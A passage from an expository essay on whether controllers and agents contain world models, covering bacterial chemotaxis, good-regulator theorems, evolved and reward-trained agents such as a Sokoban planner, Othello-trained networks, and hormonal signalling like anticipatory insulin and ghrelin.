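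The recovery depends on small chemical tags called methyl groups, which make the receptors more active. One enzyme attaches them at a roughly constant rate, and another removes them, but only from active receptors. When aspartate quietens the receptors, removal slows down while attachment carries on. The tags accumulate, and activity rises until removal keeps pace with attachment again. In a simplified form,

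change in methylation = *r* − *b* × activity

where *r* is the rate of attachment and *b* sets the speed of removal. Methylation stops changing only when activity equals *r* ÷ *b*, and the amount of aspartate does not appear in that expression.

Suppose *r* is 2 and *b* is 4 per minute, so resting activity is 0.5. Each extra methyl group raises activity by 0.1, and a new dose of aspartate lowers it by 0.3. These numbers are invented, and methylation changes once a minute in the table to keep the arithmetic simple.

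| Minutes after the dose | Extra methyl groups | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Much later | 3.00 | 0.50 |

The three extra groups are the accumulated total of the earlier errors, and they offset the aspartate exactly. A cell that corrected only its present error, by adding the current shortfall to its activity, would settle at 0.35, because the correction shrinks as the shortfall does. Watt's governor has the same limitation.

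Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified this mechanism as integral feedback in 2000. They showed that the leading model of the bacterium's signalling contained it, and argued that some form of it is necessary if the return is to be exact whatever the amounts of the proteins involved. The year before, Uri Alon and colleagues had tested in living cells whether the return stays exact when the amount of a protein changes. Cells with up to about fifty times the normal amount of the attaching enzyme had a different resting rate of tumbling, but still returned to it almost exactly after a change in attractant. In the equation, more enzyme means a larger *r*, which changes the resting activity but still lets the effect of aspartate cancel.

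The bacterium's internal model is only a quantity that stays constant while nothing disturbs it, which matches a world where the background level of aspartate stays constant. If aspartate rises steadily, so that its effect grows by 0.1 a minute, methylation has to grow by one group a minute to keep up, and activity settles at 0.25. The cell then tumbles less for as long as the rise continues, so it keeps swimming towards the source. To return activity exactly to its usual level during the rise, the cell would need a second running total, and it would lose this way of finding food.

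Methylation is a better candidate for representation than the governor's arms, because it preserves a trace of recent conditions and is briefly wrong after each change. But it has only one use, and nobody could predict from it what the bacterium's actions would lead to. The internal model principle therefore does not show that good controllers need world models, even though engineers use the word "model", and even if the same scheme governs something as complicated as the body's control of blood sugar by insulin.

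### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every regulator, including those that Conant and Ashby set aside. They do this by redefining what it means to have a model. Under their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can assign it beliefs about its environment that change with new information as a reasoner's beliefs would.

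Suppose, as a simple example, that a thermostat reads the temperature once a minute, in whole degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19° or below, turns it off at 21° or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Any temperature from 18° to 22° is acceptable. If the room starts at 19° with the heater on, it warms to 21°, where the heater goes off, then cools to 19°, where the heater comes on again, and the cycle repeats.

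The system never leaves these four combinations of heater and temperature, and all four are acceptable. Virgo and colleagues call such a set a regulating set, and an agent is a good regulator if it has one. The observer derives the thermostat's beliefs from this set. While the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19° or 20°, and while it is off, at 20° or 21°.

| Heater now | Assigned belief | Expected after a minute | Reading | Conclusion from the reading | Belief assigned next |
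|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19° or 20° | 20° or 21° | 20° | 20° | 19° or 20° |
| On | 19° or 20° | 20° or 21° | 21° | 21° | 20° or 21° |
| Off | 20° or 21° | 19° or 20° | 20° | 20° | 20° or 21° |
| Off | 20° or 21° | 19° or 20° | 19° | 19° | 19° or 20° |

In every row, the next assigned belief allows for the temperature that a careful reasoner would infer. The belief is vaguer than the reasoner's conclusion, but Virgo and colleagues permit this because a reasoner may forget what it no longer needs. They prove that if an agent regulates, an observer can always assign it beliefs in this way. They also prove that an agent is a regulator if its assigned beliefs update properly and always imply that its goal is met.

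The beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices. The thermostat has larger regulating sets too, and an observer who used the largest would assign it the belief that the room is between 18° and 21° whenever the heater is on. Nothing in the thermostat makes either assignment the right one. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

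Some of the interpretations are also trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its assigned belief never changes, however complicated the door's surroundings are. A detective eliminating suspects passes through many states, and the assigned beliefs change with what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how far a system is from the trivial case, and without one the theorem gives little support to the representational account. Someone who knows the thermostat's switching rule can predict everything it does without assigning it beliefs, which is close to Egan's view that content is a gloss on the mechanism.

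Ruffini defines what it means for a regulator to contain a model, in a way that needs no observer. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, and says the regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest possible description of the world. A regulator does well if it makes the world's output simpler than it would otherwise be. He proves that the probability of any particular pairing of a world and a regulator that share no structure halves with each extra bit of simplification, and infers that successful regulators very probably share structure with their worlds.

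That inference is doubtful. An off switch turns the complicated output of a noisy machine into silence, yet it has almost nothing in common with the machine. Each particular noisy machine is improbable by Ruffini's reckoning, but there are so many of them that the probability of getting one or another may not be low.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Each of these regulators has one goal. A theorem from Google DeepMind reaches a much stronger conclusion about agents that can pursue many. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts with Brooks's claim, asks whether a flexible agent could do without a world model, and concludes that it could not.

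Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and any state can be reached from any other. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its policy gives one action for each goal and each history of events so far. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state at some point and then moving to another in the very next step, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

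The proof shows how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pressing a lever releases a pellet with probability 0.7, but someone watching the agent does not know this. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- pull a chain, then press the lever ten times and get at most *k* pellets
- ring a bell, then press the lever ten times and get more than *k* pellets

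The agent cannot influence how many pellets ten presses will bring. It can only pick the more likely result, and its first action shows which one it has picked. The observer repeats the offer with larger and larger values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* pellets | Chance of more than *k* pellets | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Ring the bell |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Ring the bell |
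| 7 | 62% | 38% | Pull the chain |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Pull the chain |

The agent switches at *k* = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers all the environment's probabilities, which make up a world model in the sense that matters for planning.

An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late, so the estimate may be wrong. If *p* is the true probability and *n* the depth of the goals, Richens and colleagues prove that

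error ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each press adds two subgoals, pressing the lever and getting the result, and the opening action adds one, so 50 presses make a depth of 101. For a perfect agent and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 100), or about 0.07. This limit is higher than it needs to be, because a perfect agent switches within one pellet of the average, which keeps the true error to about 0.02 or less. For an agent that does only half as well as possible, the error is still at most 0.1. For a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at this depth is about 0.004, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

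Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen. However, the agents had been built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. It does not show what the procedure would find in an agent trained without one.

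The result does not hold for agents with only immediate goals. If such an agent wants a pellet from its next action and chooses the left lever over the right, the observer learns only that the left lever is at least as likely to deliver one. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices about immediate results put no limits on the individual probabilities. A chaining learner with a single kind of reward also falls outside the theorem, even when its reward is many steps away, because nobody can set it other goals.

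### Agents that guess and agents that cannot see

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and can always see its state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions. An agent that may choose at random must have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the chain and the bell every time, do at least half as well as the best agent, and reveal nothing about the lever. The limits on the error are also looser. For a probability of 0.5 and 50 presses, the two formulas give these figures:

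| Failure rate | Largest error, no random choices | Largest error, random choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | No limit |

The extension to agents that cannot see everything is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can move at random after its opening action and still achieve the goals in the proof as well as any agent could. With no time limit, it will eventually reach the lever and press it often enough, though it may not be able to tell that it has achieved a goal. It only has to choose correctly between the chain and the bell at the start.

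So by the theorem's standard, an agent can have a complete world model even if it could not use that model to find its way anywhere. Cifuentes suspects the result would fail if the agent also had to be quick. He also notes that an agent whose goals concerned only what it can observe would not need to know the underlying probabilities.

### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This does not follow if "model-free" describes how an agent makes its choices, as it does for rats in devaluation experiments. They say that their proof establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Similarly, anyone with a year's tide tables can work out roughly how long the moon takes to go round the earth, but a sailor can look up the time of high water without working this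 out.

A simple agent could be like the sailor. The proof only requires the agent to do well on a small set of goals, about 50 for each probability when there are 50 presses. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 probabilities, so the agent would need only a list of about 100,000 correct opening actions and fixed routes between the states. An agent that used this list would contain a world model by the theorem's standard, although it would not use the probabilities to choose its actions. It could learn the list from reward, one entry at a time.

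Natural selection can also put information about probabilities into behaviour. Suppose, in Mitchell's model, that the benefit of a head start on maltose is three times the loss from making the proteins needlessly. A biologist who assumes that selection has favoured the better response can then infer from *E. coli*'s early response to lactose that maltose followed lactose more than a quarter of the time in the bacterium's past, although no cell has estimated that probability.

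A better argument that general agents use their models starts from the number of possible goals. Cifuentes notes that this number grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. No list could hold an answer for each goal, and no history of reward could have covered them all. An agent that did well on goals it had never encountered would have to work out its answers from something much more compact, and a set of transition probabilities is the obvious candidate. This argument from economy is not part of the proof, and it applies only to agents with very broad abilities, whereas the rats that chose between a lever and a chain had two actions and two foods.

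An experimenter could test whether an agent uses its model by disabling the lever and letting the agent discover this while it pursues one goal, much as others have tested rats by spoiling their food. Only an agent that works from a model should then adjust its choices at once for every other goal that involves the lever. The experimenter could also alter the agent's inner states directly, as researchers have done with a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

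Richens and colleagues warn that tests of the second kind risk circularity, because an agent that responds sensibly to such alterations must already have a model of causes. The reasoning would be circular if the experimenter assumed a sensible response. But the experimenter can observe what the agent does, and an agent that works from a list could fail.

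## What selection and reward build inside artificial agents

Disputes about ravens and rats often depend on facts that nobody recorded, such as what a bird had learned about an object before the test. Artificial agents remove much of this uncertainty. An engineer who evolves a simulated creature from random beginnings, or trains a network with rewards, knows that only selection or reward shaped its behaviour. The engineer can also inspect every internal state, change one and run the agent again.

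The roboticist Inman Harvey, in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, calls such work "philosophy of mind with a screwdriver". If a creature built only from known parts shows foresight or memory, then that ability does not require any further ingredient. Harvey accepts that animals may do the same thing differently. The designer also influences the result by choosing the parts and the scoring. Harvey notes that robots scored on distance travelled in a fixed time typically evolve to spin in tight circles.

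### Information the sensors do not supply

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure, R, of how much an agent's inner states carry about its surroundings beyond what its sensors show. If E stands for the state of the environment, S for the sensors and M for the inner states, then

R = H(E given S) − H(E given S and M)

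H is entropy, here the uncertainty about the environment. R is the uncertainty that remains after reading the sensors, minus the uncertainty that remains after reading both the sensors and the inner states. R excludes information available from the sensors because otherwise a camera would count as representing whatever was in front of it.

Suppose all that matters is whether a falling block is drifting left or right. Both directions are equally likely, so someone with no other information has one bit of uncertainty. The agent has one inner node that can be on or off.

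| Sensors at this moment | Inner node | Uncertainty from sensors alone | Uncertainty with the node | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look the same either way | On whenever the block drifts right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Look the same either way | As above, but wrong one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Look the same either way | On or off at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Show the direction | On whenever the block drifts right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

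R measures how much information a state carries beyond the present stimulus. A node that was on whenever the block drifted left would also score one bit, so R does not determine what the node stands for or when it is mistaken. R also does not show that the agent uses the information. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, describe R as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed", and point out that an agent could hold information about an approaching threat and do nothing about it.

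### Evolving agents to catch blocks

Marstaller and colleagues applied R to simulated agents with only 16 nodes each. An agent moved along the bottom row of a 20 by 20 grid while a block fell diagonally towards it, taking 20 steps to land. It had to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It had four upward-looking sensors with a gap of two units in the middle, so a small block directly overhead could go undetected. Most sensor patterns could come from a block of either size, so to do well an agent had to compare what it sensed at different moments.

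The team evolved two kinds of controller. One was a neural network, in which each node adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function. The other, called a Markov brain, consists of on-off nodes joined by logic gates. In both, a genome made of a string of numbers specified the wiring. Each generation of 100 agents faced all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction. The score that governed reproduction was multiplied by 1.1 for each correct response and divided by 1.1 for each mistake, so turning one mistake into a success raised it by 21 per cent. Copying introduced random mutations. The team ran evolution 200 times for each kind of controller, with 10,000 generations per run.

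Average performance and average R rose together over the generations in both kinds of agent. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains ended with perfect scores, while the best neural network got 77 of the 80 trials right. Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55, but among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R rises with fitness whatever the system, but the neural networks support this only weakly, because R did not distinguish the better networks from the worse ones.

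The agents' movements give better evidence that their inner states affected behaviour. Apart from an early improvement, current sensor readings predicted the agents' next move less well as the Markov brains evolved, and inner states accounted for more of it. Inner states also carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present, which suits a task that requires comparing moments. Selection had produced a capacity to detect a block's direction, which each agent used anew in each trial because the genome did not contain the direction of any block.

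This does not show that selection readily produces representation. According to Schossau and colleagues, no purely reactive machine can solve the block task, so any agent with a perfect score needed some memory. But only about one population in ten reached the best solution, and the rest usually got stuck at around 80 per cent of its score. A mutation that improves an agent's inner states without yet improving its behaviour gives no advantage, so the population can lose that mutation by chance. Schossau and colleagues therefore multiplied the agents' scores by measures of their inner organisation, including R, and found that well-chosen measures helped populations reach the best solutions.

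### When selection favours representation

Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015), in *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, start from the opposite observation, that simulated evolution does not generally produce representation. Their standard is higher than R because it requires particular parts of a system to correspond to particular parts of the world. Evolved networks usually spread information about each part of the world across the whole network.

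Their explanation is that different inner structures can produce equally good behaviour, and the structures that use the fewest resources tend not to mirror the world. Inner structure matters when behaviour has to change. Suppose one animal has stored the right turn for each of twenty junctions, and another has a map. If a rockfall closes a passage and changes the best turn at ten junctions, the first animal has to relearn ten turns, whereas the second has to delete one passage from its map. Selection acts only on behaviour, but behaviour includes how fast an animal recovers from a rockfall, so selection can favour the map.

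Arnold and colleagues therefore propose two conditions. Selection for learning should favour inborn structures with parts that correspond to the features of the world that tend to change. Selection for second-order learning, learning that changes how an animal learns afterwards, should favour the ability to build new representations during life. For example, suppose a rat has explored a maze with three routes and then finds the shortest one blocked. If the block lies beyond the point where the two shorter routes meet, the rat should go straight to the longest. One glimpse of the block can have this effect only because exploring has changed what the rat learns from it.

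In one experiment with evolved neural networks, agents had to collect food, and some had to learn after birth which output moved them in which direction. Their networks became more compact than those that evolved to do the same job from birth. They also processed the left and right halves of the visual field as mirror images, which the other networks did not.

In another study, networks evolved to solve the three-route maze, and all the successful ones stored its layout. But the researchers had supplied them with grids of neurons modelled on the rat's hippocampus, so selection did not have to produce that structure by itself.

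A simulated social task gives cleaner evidence, because the networks had no such structure and the experiment included a control. Each agent had to predict a partner's actions, which depended on the surroundings and on a hidden "mental state", a short string of bits. When the hidden state kept changing one bit at a time, the evolved networks stored each bit in its own small set of connections, and the researchers could read and alter single bits. When the state stayed the same during an encounter, the networks learned to predict the partner well without storing the bits separately in this way. Both groups must have stored information about their partner, so the changing state seems to have affected how they stored it.

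Arnold and colleagues did not prove that the maze is unsolvable without second-order learning, and they leave open whether these effects are major or minor in the natural world. Their theory predicts that selection will not favour such structures where the resources needed to run them matter more than adaptability.

Harvey doubts that evolved networks contain any representations. In his view, a symbol stands for something only to a user, and a network contains users only if an observer divides it into parts that send each other messages. An observer can usually divide a network in many ways, with little reason to prefer one. Researchers can test a division by changing a part that supposedly stands for one thing. If the rest of the network then acts as though that thing had changed, they have identified something the network itself depends on.

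### A planner trained by reward

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran this check on an agent that plays Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, earned 10 for finishing and lost 0.01 for each step. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of the test puzzles, which it had not seen before.

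The agent is a network with three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times per move. The team trained probes, simple formulas that predict a fact from a weighted sum of those numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, if it ever would. The other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. For push directions, the team reports scores of 0.92 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.4 for the same kind of probe given only the board.

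The guesses, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples the agent first aimed two boxes at the same target and then redirected one, or gave up a route it could not have carried out. The team also considered a rival hypothesis, that the agent stores its next ten moves as a list, but probes for those moves did little better than probes given only the board.

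The arrows might be readable and still play no part in producing the agent's moves. To test this, the team built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short way. The team then used the probes' weights to alter the agent's inner numbers, marking the squares on the short way as ones it would never use and the start of the long way with the appropriate direction. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long way, alongside the results of random alterations of similar size.

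| Layer altered | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for the agent's own path are very strong. Those for the boxes are weaker, especially in the first layer, but well above chance in the third.

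The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps before it could move. This gave its network 15 more rounds of computation, and the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. They then designed 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target earns a point but closes the corridor for good. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, and the vast majority when it had time to compute first. It could also solve such levels without waiting if the researchers added the right arrows to its inner state.

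Bush and colleagues call this planning, which they define as forming possible courses of action, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. The evidence that the plans guide action is excellent. The evidence that the agent evaluates them rests more on selected examples, although the corridor levels are hard to explain without such evaluation. The network's design also helped, not just reward. It had a place for each square of the board, which made a plan in the form of arrows easier to learn. Preliminary results from a plainer network also suggest planning, but the team leaves open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

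The Sokoban agent has only one goal, so the theorem on general agents does not cover it, but it still learned to predict some of the effects of its actions. "Model-free" therefore describes how its designers trained it but is a poor description of what it learned. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) note in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* that researchers usually treat the choice between model-free and model-based training as one of method. Likewise, even if the ravens learned from rewards to choose a tool for later use, those rewards could in principle have taught them to plan.

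### Predicting the next word

A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of text, and researchers disagree about whether this builds a world model. Many of them study networks that learn the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models in this way and matched their internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work in which altering a network's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. By contrast, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained networks small new tasks and found that they generalised more from which moves were legal next than from the position itself. Their network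 for planetary orbits predicted orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravity failed to emerge even with 20 billion pieces of training data. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, can explain both sets of Othello results. Their networks best represented the squares that affect which moves are legal next, but also represented the others, because training on errors in later predictions also adjusts the network's earlier states. Evidence on full-size language models is also mixed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which strong models were unreliable at predicting what would happen next in text games, and a 2025 test in which the best models scored well below people at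 identifying which action had turned one situation into another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that varied text can teach a model something about actions and their results, and that training on records of interaction improves this knowledge. Next-word training probably builds the parts of a world model that help with prediction, and represents most accurately those that help most.

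### Two parts of one explanation

There are two compatible explanations for why the Sokoban agent, given time, pushes the box away from the mouth of the corridor. One is that, over millions of moves, rewards favoured whatever in the network led to finished puzzles. The other is that the agent's inner state now marks the corridor as a route it will need. The history of reward explains why the agent forms plans at all, and the plan explains why it makes this push on a board it has never seen, so each explanation supplies something the other leaves out.

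The agent's history produced its plans, so someone who thinks that representations add nothing to that history could say it is all one needs in principle. The record of the history is as complete as any could be, but nobody would have learned from it that the agent builds its routes from both ends. The team discovered that by looking inside the agent. The alterations are even stronger evidence, because the altered and unaltered agents took different routes even though they had been through the same 250 million moves. As with the fly whose heading signal experimenters moved, a follower of Skinner would need a rule for predicting the effect of the alteration, and the rule that worked was to ask what the altered numbers stood for.

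Dretske's argument about the rat and the light left open whether content has any effect once learning is over. Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's inner state after it had finished learning, and its behaviour changed to fit the new content. The same alteration led to different moves on different boards, and the simplest description of what those moves had in common is that they avoided the marked squares, though Egan could still call "the agent will never step here" a gloss on a pattern of numbers.

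Some agents need no such description. Harvey gives the example of a toy vehicle with two light sensors, each wired to the motor of the wheel on the opposite side so that more light turns that wheel faster. The vehicle steers towards a lamp and follows the lamp when it moves. If evolution had produced this vehicle, its wiring and the advantage of reaching light would explain its behaviour completely.

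## Hormones as a test case

Hormones are a harder case than either Harvey's toy vehicle or the Sokoban agent. A hormone is a molecule that a gland or another organ releases into the blood. The blood carries it round the body, but it affects only cells with a matching receptor, a protein that binds the hormone and changes what the cell does. When the blood becomes too concentrated, for example, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. In *Hormonal computing*, Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues (2023) contrast the slow broadcast of hormones with the fast, fixed connections of the nervous system.

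Drinking a litre of water dilutes the blood directly. Vasopressin has the same effect only because the kidneys have receptors for it, and it is useful only because the hypothalamus releases it at the right time. Hormones do not usually supply the energy for the changes they set off, as van den Berg notes in *On a general theoretical foundation for endocrinology*. Vasopressin carries information and changes the body to suit the circumstances, yet few people would call a rise in vasopressin a thought. Anyone who thinks hormones represent must therefore accept representations where hardly anybody looks for a mind, while anyone who denies it must explain what a nerve cell's activity has that a hormone lacks.

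### Insulin before the sugar arrives

Beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood. They release most of it after blood glucose has risen, to correct an error that has already occurred. But in many animals the taste of food triggers some insulin release before any of the food's glucose reaches the blood. Like Conant and Ashby's cow in a cold wind, the body responds to the cause of a disturbance before the disturbance occurs. According to *Mice Condition Cephalic-Phase Insulin Release to Flavors Associated with Postoral Actions*, nerve endings in the pancreas release acetylcholine, which makes the beta cells respond to glucose faster and more strongly.

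Mittelman, Ashkar and colleagues (2025), in *Mice Condition Cephalic Insulin Responses to the Flavor of Different Laboratory Chows*, asked whether mice have to learn this response. They fasted mice for 14 hours, then took blood before and after each mouse chewed a pellet for 15 seconds. The two chows they used had similar amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein, but the standard chow smelt strongly and the purified one had no smell that people could detect. The table gives the median change in insulin.

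| Chow in the test | Mice raised on it | Mice new to it | After 2 weeks on it | After 4 weeks on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +72% | +9% | At least +43% | At least +43% |
| Purified | +53% | −4% | +1% | +39% |

The three smallest changes are no larger than chance would produce, and blood glucose did not change during any of these tests. Five seconds of chewing was not enough, and Mittelman and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier report that a single bite was enough.

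A new food might have made the mice wary, and stress can suppress insulin release, so the table alone does not prove that they had learned what the chow does to the body. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory makes learning a more likely explanation. Mice learned to release insulin at the taste of a solution containing 32 per cent maltodextrin, a carbohydrate that digestion turns into glucose, but not at the taste of a 16 per cent solution, although they had the same time to get used to it. The strength of the after-effects therefore seems to matter, not just familiarity.

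The mice could also use different cues. Damaging their sense of smell abolished the response to the standard chow but not to the purified one. Mice can learn that a new flavour means nourishment. Insulin release therefore comes closer than the toad's T5-2 cells to meeting Dretske's requirement that a creature be able to learn new signs of what it represents.

Anticipatory insulin does well on three of the four questions for judging a representation. It concerns glucose that has not yet arrived. In mice, a flavour can come to release insulin, probably because it came before nourishment in the past. The insulin response can also be wrong. *Is the Use of Artificial Sweeteners Beneficial for Patients with Diabetes Mellitus?* describes fasting volunteers who rinsed their mouths with various solutions for 45 seconds and spat them out. Saccharin raised their insulin, although no sugar was coming.

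Insulin does worst on the criterion of serving several goals. It has many effects, including some in the brain, but each kind of cell responds in its own fixed way, and the effects all suit an animal that is being fed. For example, *A Physiological Increase of Insulin in the Olfactory Bulb* reports that injecting insulin into the brain abolished the fast sniffing that a food smell triggers in hungry rats.

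One result looks like outcome devaluation. Rats release insulin when they first taste a glucose or saccharin solution, but much less after an experimenter has followed the drink with an injection that causes nausea. In the lever experiments, however, the devalued food was absent when the rat chose. Here the rat tastes the same solution that came before its illness, so it does not have to recall an absent food.

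In people the response is hard to establish. *Cephalic phase of insulin secretion in response to a meal* reports an early rise in insulin that glucose did not cause, but its size was unrelated to how well people then handled the glucose. *Exacting Responses* found no reliable response when volunteers tasted and chewed specially made foods. By one published criterion, 54 per cent of the insulin curves showed a response, but the curves for two other hormones did not support that division between responses and non-responses. Insulin also fluctuates by itself between meals, often by more than the taste of food changes it. In a notice from the Swiss nutrition society SGE, Wolfgang Langhans of ETH Zurich suggests that the confusion arises partly because human beta cells, unlike those of laboratory animals, have hardly any nerve supply from the vagus, which connects the brainstem to the gut.

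On theories of representation that depend on evolutionary history, the rise can count as a forecast if it helped people's ancestors, even if it does nothing useful in people today. But it would be odd to explain anything a person does now by citing that forecast.

### Hunger

Ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, makes people want to eat. In 2001 David Cummings and colleagues measured it in ten people who ate at fixed times. It nearly doubled just before each meal and fell to its lowest level within an hour of eating. The same year, Alison Wren and colleagues infused ghrelin into nine volunteers, who then ate 28 per cent more at a buffet. *Effects of Oro-Sensory Exposure on Satiation and Underlying Neurophysiological Mechanisms* lists ghrelin among the hormones that respond in anticipation of food. Rats that are fed at the same hour every day come to release ghrelin shortly beforehand, so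 the rise before a meal reflects the usual mealtime as well as an empty stomach.

Fat cells produce leptin, and its level rises with the amount of fat. When it falls, animals eat more. Van den Berg points out that leptin and insulin both direct the rest of the body and reach the hypothalamus, which adjusts appetite and energy use accordingly. Errors in this signalling can have drastic effects. In 1999 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues described a nine-year-old girl who could not make leptin because of a genetic defect. She weighed 94 kg, but her hypothalamus responded as it would to a body with no fat, and she ate as though she were starving. After a year of leptin injections she had lost about 16 kg.

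Ghrelin excites a group of nerve cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, and leptin inhibits them. When experimenters switch these cells on with light, a well-fed mouse starts eating within minutes. In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues recorded the cells' activity in fasted mice and found that it dropped within seconds of food appearing, before the mice had eaten any. It dropped further for more tempting food and recovered if the experimenters took the food away. If the cells only measured the body's need, their activity should have fallen gradually as the mice digested their meal.

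In the same year, Nicholas Betley and colleagues found that a cue for food could also quieten the neurons. Two years later, his laboratory reported that the drop lasted only if calories followed. The neurons' activity therefore reflects both the body's present need and a prediction of food, which can be wrong. The neurons may drive the search for food more than eating, which would explain why they fall silent once food is found. Stimulating them before food is available makes mice eat more later, so their effect also outlasts their activity.

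Hunger is a stronger candidate than insulin for a state with a goal. A hungry rat may press a lever, pull a chain or run a maze, depending on which has brought food, and this satisfies Ward's condition for a state that directs action. Rats can also use hunger for purposes unrelated to eating. In an experiment published by Terry Davidson and colleagues in 2005, some rats got a mild shock only when they had gone 24 hours without food, and others only when they had just been fed. The rats learned to use their own hunger or fullness to predict the shock. When well-fed rats then received ghrelin, they behaved more as though they had gone without food.

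This is good evidence that ghrelin's effects in the brain can be used in several ways. It is weaker evidence that ghrelin itself represents hunger, because rats can also learn to use the effects of a drug such as morphine as a cue, and nobody thinks morphine represents anything.

### Squirrels that hear a crowd

North American red squirrels live alone and defend stores of spruce cones. A young squirrel that has no territory by its first winter will probably die, and territories are scarce when there are many squirrels. In *Science* in 2013, Ben Dantzer and colleagues used records of a wild population in the Yukon to show that natural selection favoured fast-growing pups when the population was dense, but not when it was sparse. A mother can judge the density by ear, because squirrels defend their territories with a loud call known as a rattle.

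The team played recorded rattles near some females and birds' calls near others. Mothers that heard the rattles had higher levels of stress hormones in their droppings. Their pups grew faster, although the mothers had no more to eat and there were no more squirrels than before. The team then fed pregnant females peanut butter containing cortisol, a stress hormone. Their pups grew about 40 per cent faster than those of mothers that got plain peanut butter.

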